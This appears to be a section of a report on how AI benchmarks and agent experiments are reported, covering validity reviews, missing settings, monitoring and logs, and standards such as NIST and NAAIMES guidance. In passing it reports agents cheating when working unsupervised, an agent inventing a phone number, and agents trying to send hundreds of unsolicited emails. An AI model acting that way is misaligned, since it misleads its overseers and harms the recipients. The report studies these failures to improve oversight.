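Almost half of the definitions were for abilities or qualities that people define in different ways, such as "harmlessness". Five out of six papers included no statistics to help readers judge whether one model had really outperformed another.

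Some of these counts depend on judgement. Two people reviewed a sample of 46 papers, and their agreement averaged 0.52 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The review also leaves out benchmarks that companies released without peer review, so it can't show whether those are better or worse.

The researchers make eight recommendations to benchmark developers: define the ability being tested, measure only that ability, choose representative tasks, acknowledge the limits of reused data, prepare for contamination, use statistics, analyse the errors, and explain why the test is valid. They apply these to GSM8K, a set of school arithmetic problems. GSM8K does well on its definition and statistics, but its developers didn't analyse the models' errors or keep back a secret set of problems. The researchers consider it a generally valid test of school mathematics, but want more clarity from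 anyone who treats it as a test of "logical reasoning".

### What do published scores leave out?

In *Evaluation Cards*, Reuel, Chim and colleagues (2026) examined about 100,000 published results for 5,816 models on 635 benchmarks. They found that 96.5% of the records lacked at least one basic setting needed to repeat the test, such as the temperature or maximum answer length. Every record of an agent test lacked the evaluation plan and limits.

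Both the developer and an outside tester had published results for 180 combinations of model and benchmark. The outside testers' records contained 16.6% of the basic settings on average, and the developers' records contained none.

These figures may overstate how much developers leave out. The researchers collected results from leaderboards, testing software and volunteers, so their database may lack settings that a company described in a long PDF. Some models also don't let users choose a temperature. But a reader who relies on a leaderboard still lacks the missing settings, whether the developer left them out or they were lost later.

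Reuel and colleagues also found that 98.2% of the combinations had results from only one party. In 181 cases they could compare scores from several organisations on the same measure, and in 52% of these the scores differed by more than their 5% threshold. The threshold doesn't allow for chance. In the bug-fixing example, two honest runs with one attempt per task would differ by more than 5 points about one time in ten. Chance could therefore explain some of the disagreements, but it probably wouldn't produce them in half of all the cases unless most of the benchmarks were very small.

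### Recommendations for one-off experiments

An experiment such as the $20,000 compiler has no average and no margin of error, so readers depend even more on a full account of what happened. Kapoor and colleagues make six recommendations for such projects, which they call preliminary:

1. State which ability the experiment measures and what a success would show.
2. Let people help with obstacles unrelated to that ability, but record when, why and how they did.
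3. Analyse the logs of the agent's work and publish them.
4. Monitor the agent automatically while it runs.
5. Rehearse before the real run.
6. Report the cost along with the result.

They found that almost every earlier experiment of this kind lacked a clear statement of the ability being tested, a record of human help, public logs, or an account of cost and capability together. In one project, an OpenAI employee had Codex work alone for 25 hours on a design tool, and it wrote 35,000 lines of code. The published account describes how the agent planned and checked its work, but it doesn't analyse in depth what the finished tool can and can't do, so readers can't tell whether a designer would want it.

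In another experiment, researchers asked Claude Code and Codex to train a model that could act as a general-purpose computer. Claude Code succeeded when a person guided it, but both agents cheated when they worked alone. A report that described only the successful model would have credited Claude Code for the person's guidance.

Help can also come from work people did earlier. An engineer at Cloudflare used Claude to rebuild Next.js, a widely used tool for making websites, for about $1,100. According to Kapoor and colleagues, programmers who examined the result pointed out that it depended heavily on existing software and its tests. The same agent might do far worse on a project without tests to guide it.

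The logs can contain details that the result leaves out, such as the phone number that the agent in the App Store experiment made up. They can run to hundreds of millions of tokens, so publishing them lets other people look for things the experimenters may have missed. Live monitoring does more to prevent harm than to improve the report. In AI Village, a project in which several agents pursue open-ended goals, agents tried to send hundreds of unsolicited emails. Live monitoring might have stopped them, which reading the logs afterwards could not do.

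### Does anyone follow the reporting standards?

Official bodies have started to ask for many of the same details. NIST's January 2026 draft has a section on analysing and reporting results, but companies don't have to follow it. NAAIMES notes that the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI requires evaluations to be reproducible and externally valid. NAAIMES's own July 2026 guidance is mainly for outside testers. Other documents cover tests of agents, although NAAIMES considers many of the guidance's practices suitable for those tests too.

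*STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025) is a more specific standard for reporting tests of whether a model could help someone make chemical or biological weapons. A report gets one point for each criterion it satisfies and half a point for each it partly satisfies. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) applies the standard to three companies' reports. All three came out before the standard, so the comparison can't show whether companies follow it.

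The data from Reuel and colleagues likewise came too early to measure the effect of NAAIMES's guidance, but they show how far reporting had to improve. NAAIMES considers preregistration best practice, yet none of the 635 benchmarks in the database had a link to a preregistered plan. For the typical benchmark, the database contained only 10.7% of the information that the researchers think readers need.

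### The costs of full reporting

Publishing a test's logs may reveal its tasks and answers, which developers could then train on, even by accident. The Canadian government's guidance, ISED's *What information should AI evaluators share?*, therefore advises evaluators to withhold details that would undermine a test or help someone misuse a model. A company could publish the logs for a few tasks, stop using those tasks, and let an outside auditor read the remaining logs.

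Another solution is to have someone else run the test. MeriTalk's *NIST Launches AI Technology Evaluation Program* describes a service in which experts submit datasets, developers submit models, and NIST tests all the models on the hidden data with the same scoring. It will start with models that process images as well as text, on tasks from quantum science, genomics and public safety. If the service works as planned, it will reduce the risk that test data leaks or that models are graded differently. But keeping the data hidden makes mistakes harder to find, and the unpublished FrontierMath problems contained many errors.

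Repeated runs can be expensive. The 1,000 attempts in the bug-fixing example would cost only $1,800, but ARC Prize's runs of Astra cost between $17,000 and $50,000 each, so running every setup five times would have cost well over a million dollars. Testers can save money by repeating only a random sample of the tasks. Repeating 40 of the 200 bugs would take 160 extra attempts instead of 800 and would still give a rough idea of how consistent the agent is. NAAIMES leaves open which practices testers with little money should put first. Many of the details in the first table are cheap to report because the tester already has them. A company that can't afford five runs can still publish its harness, budget and the number of failures in its single run.

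Companies also have commercial reasons to leave failures out. Eriksson and colleagues conclude that commercial and competitive pressures shape how people use benchmarks, often favouring record scores. If one company reports that its agent fixes 48% of bugs every time, and a rival advertises that its agent fixes 87% at least once in five attempts, the first agent will look worse even if the two are identical, so the first company has little reason to publish the lower figure alone. Large customers could change this by asking every bidder for the same figures, measured on the customer's own tasks, and assuming that any figure a bidder won't provide is bad.
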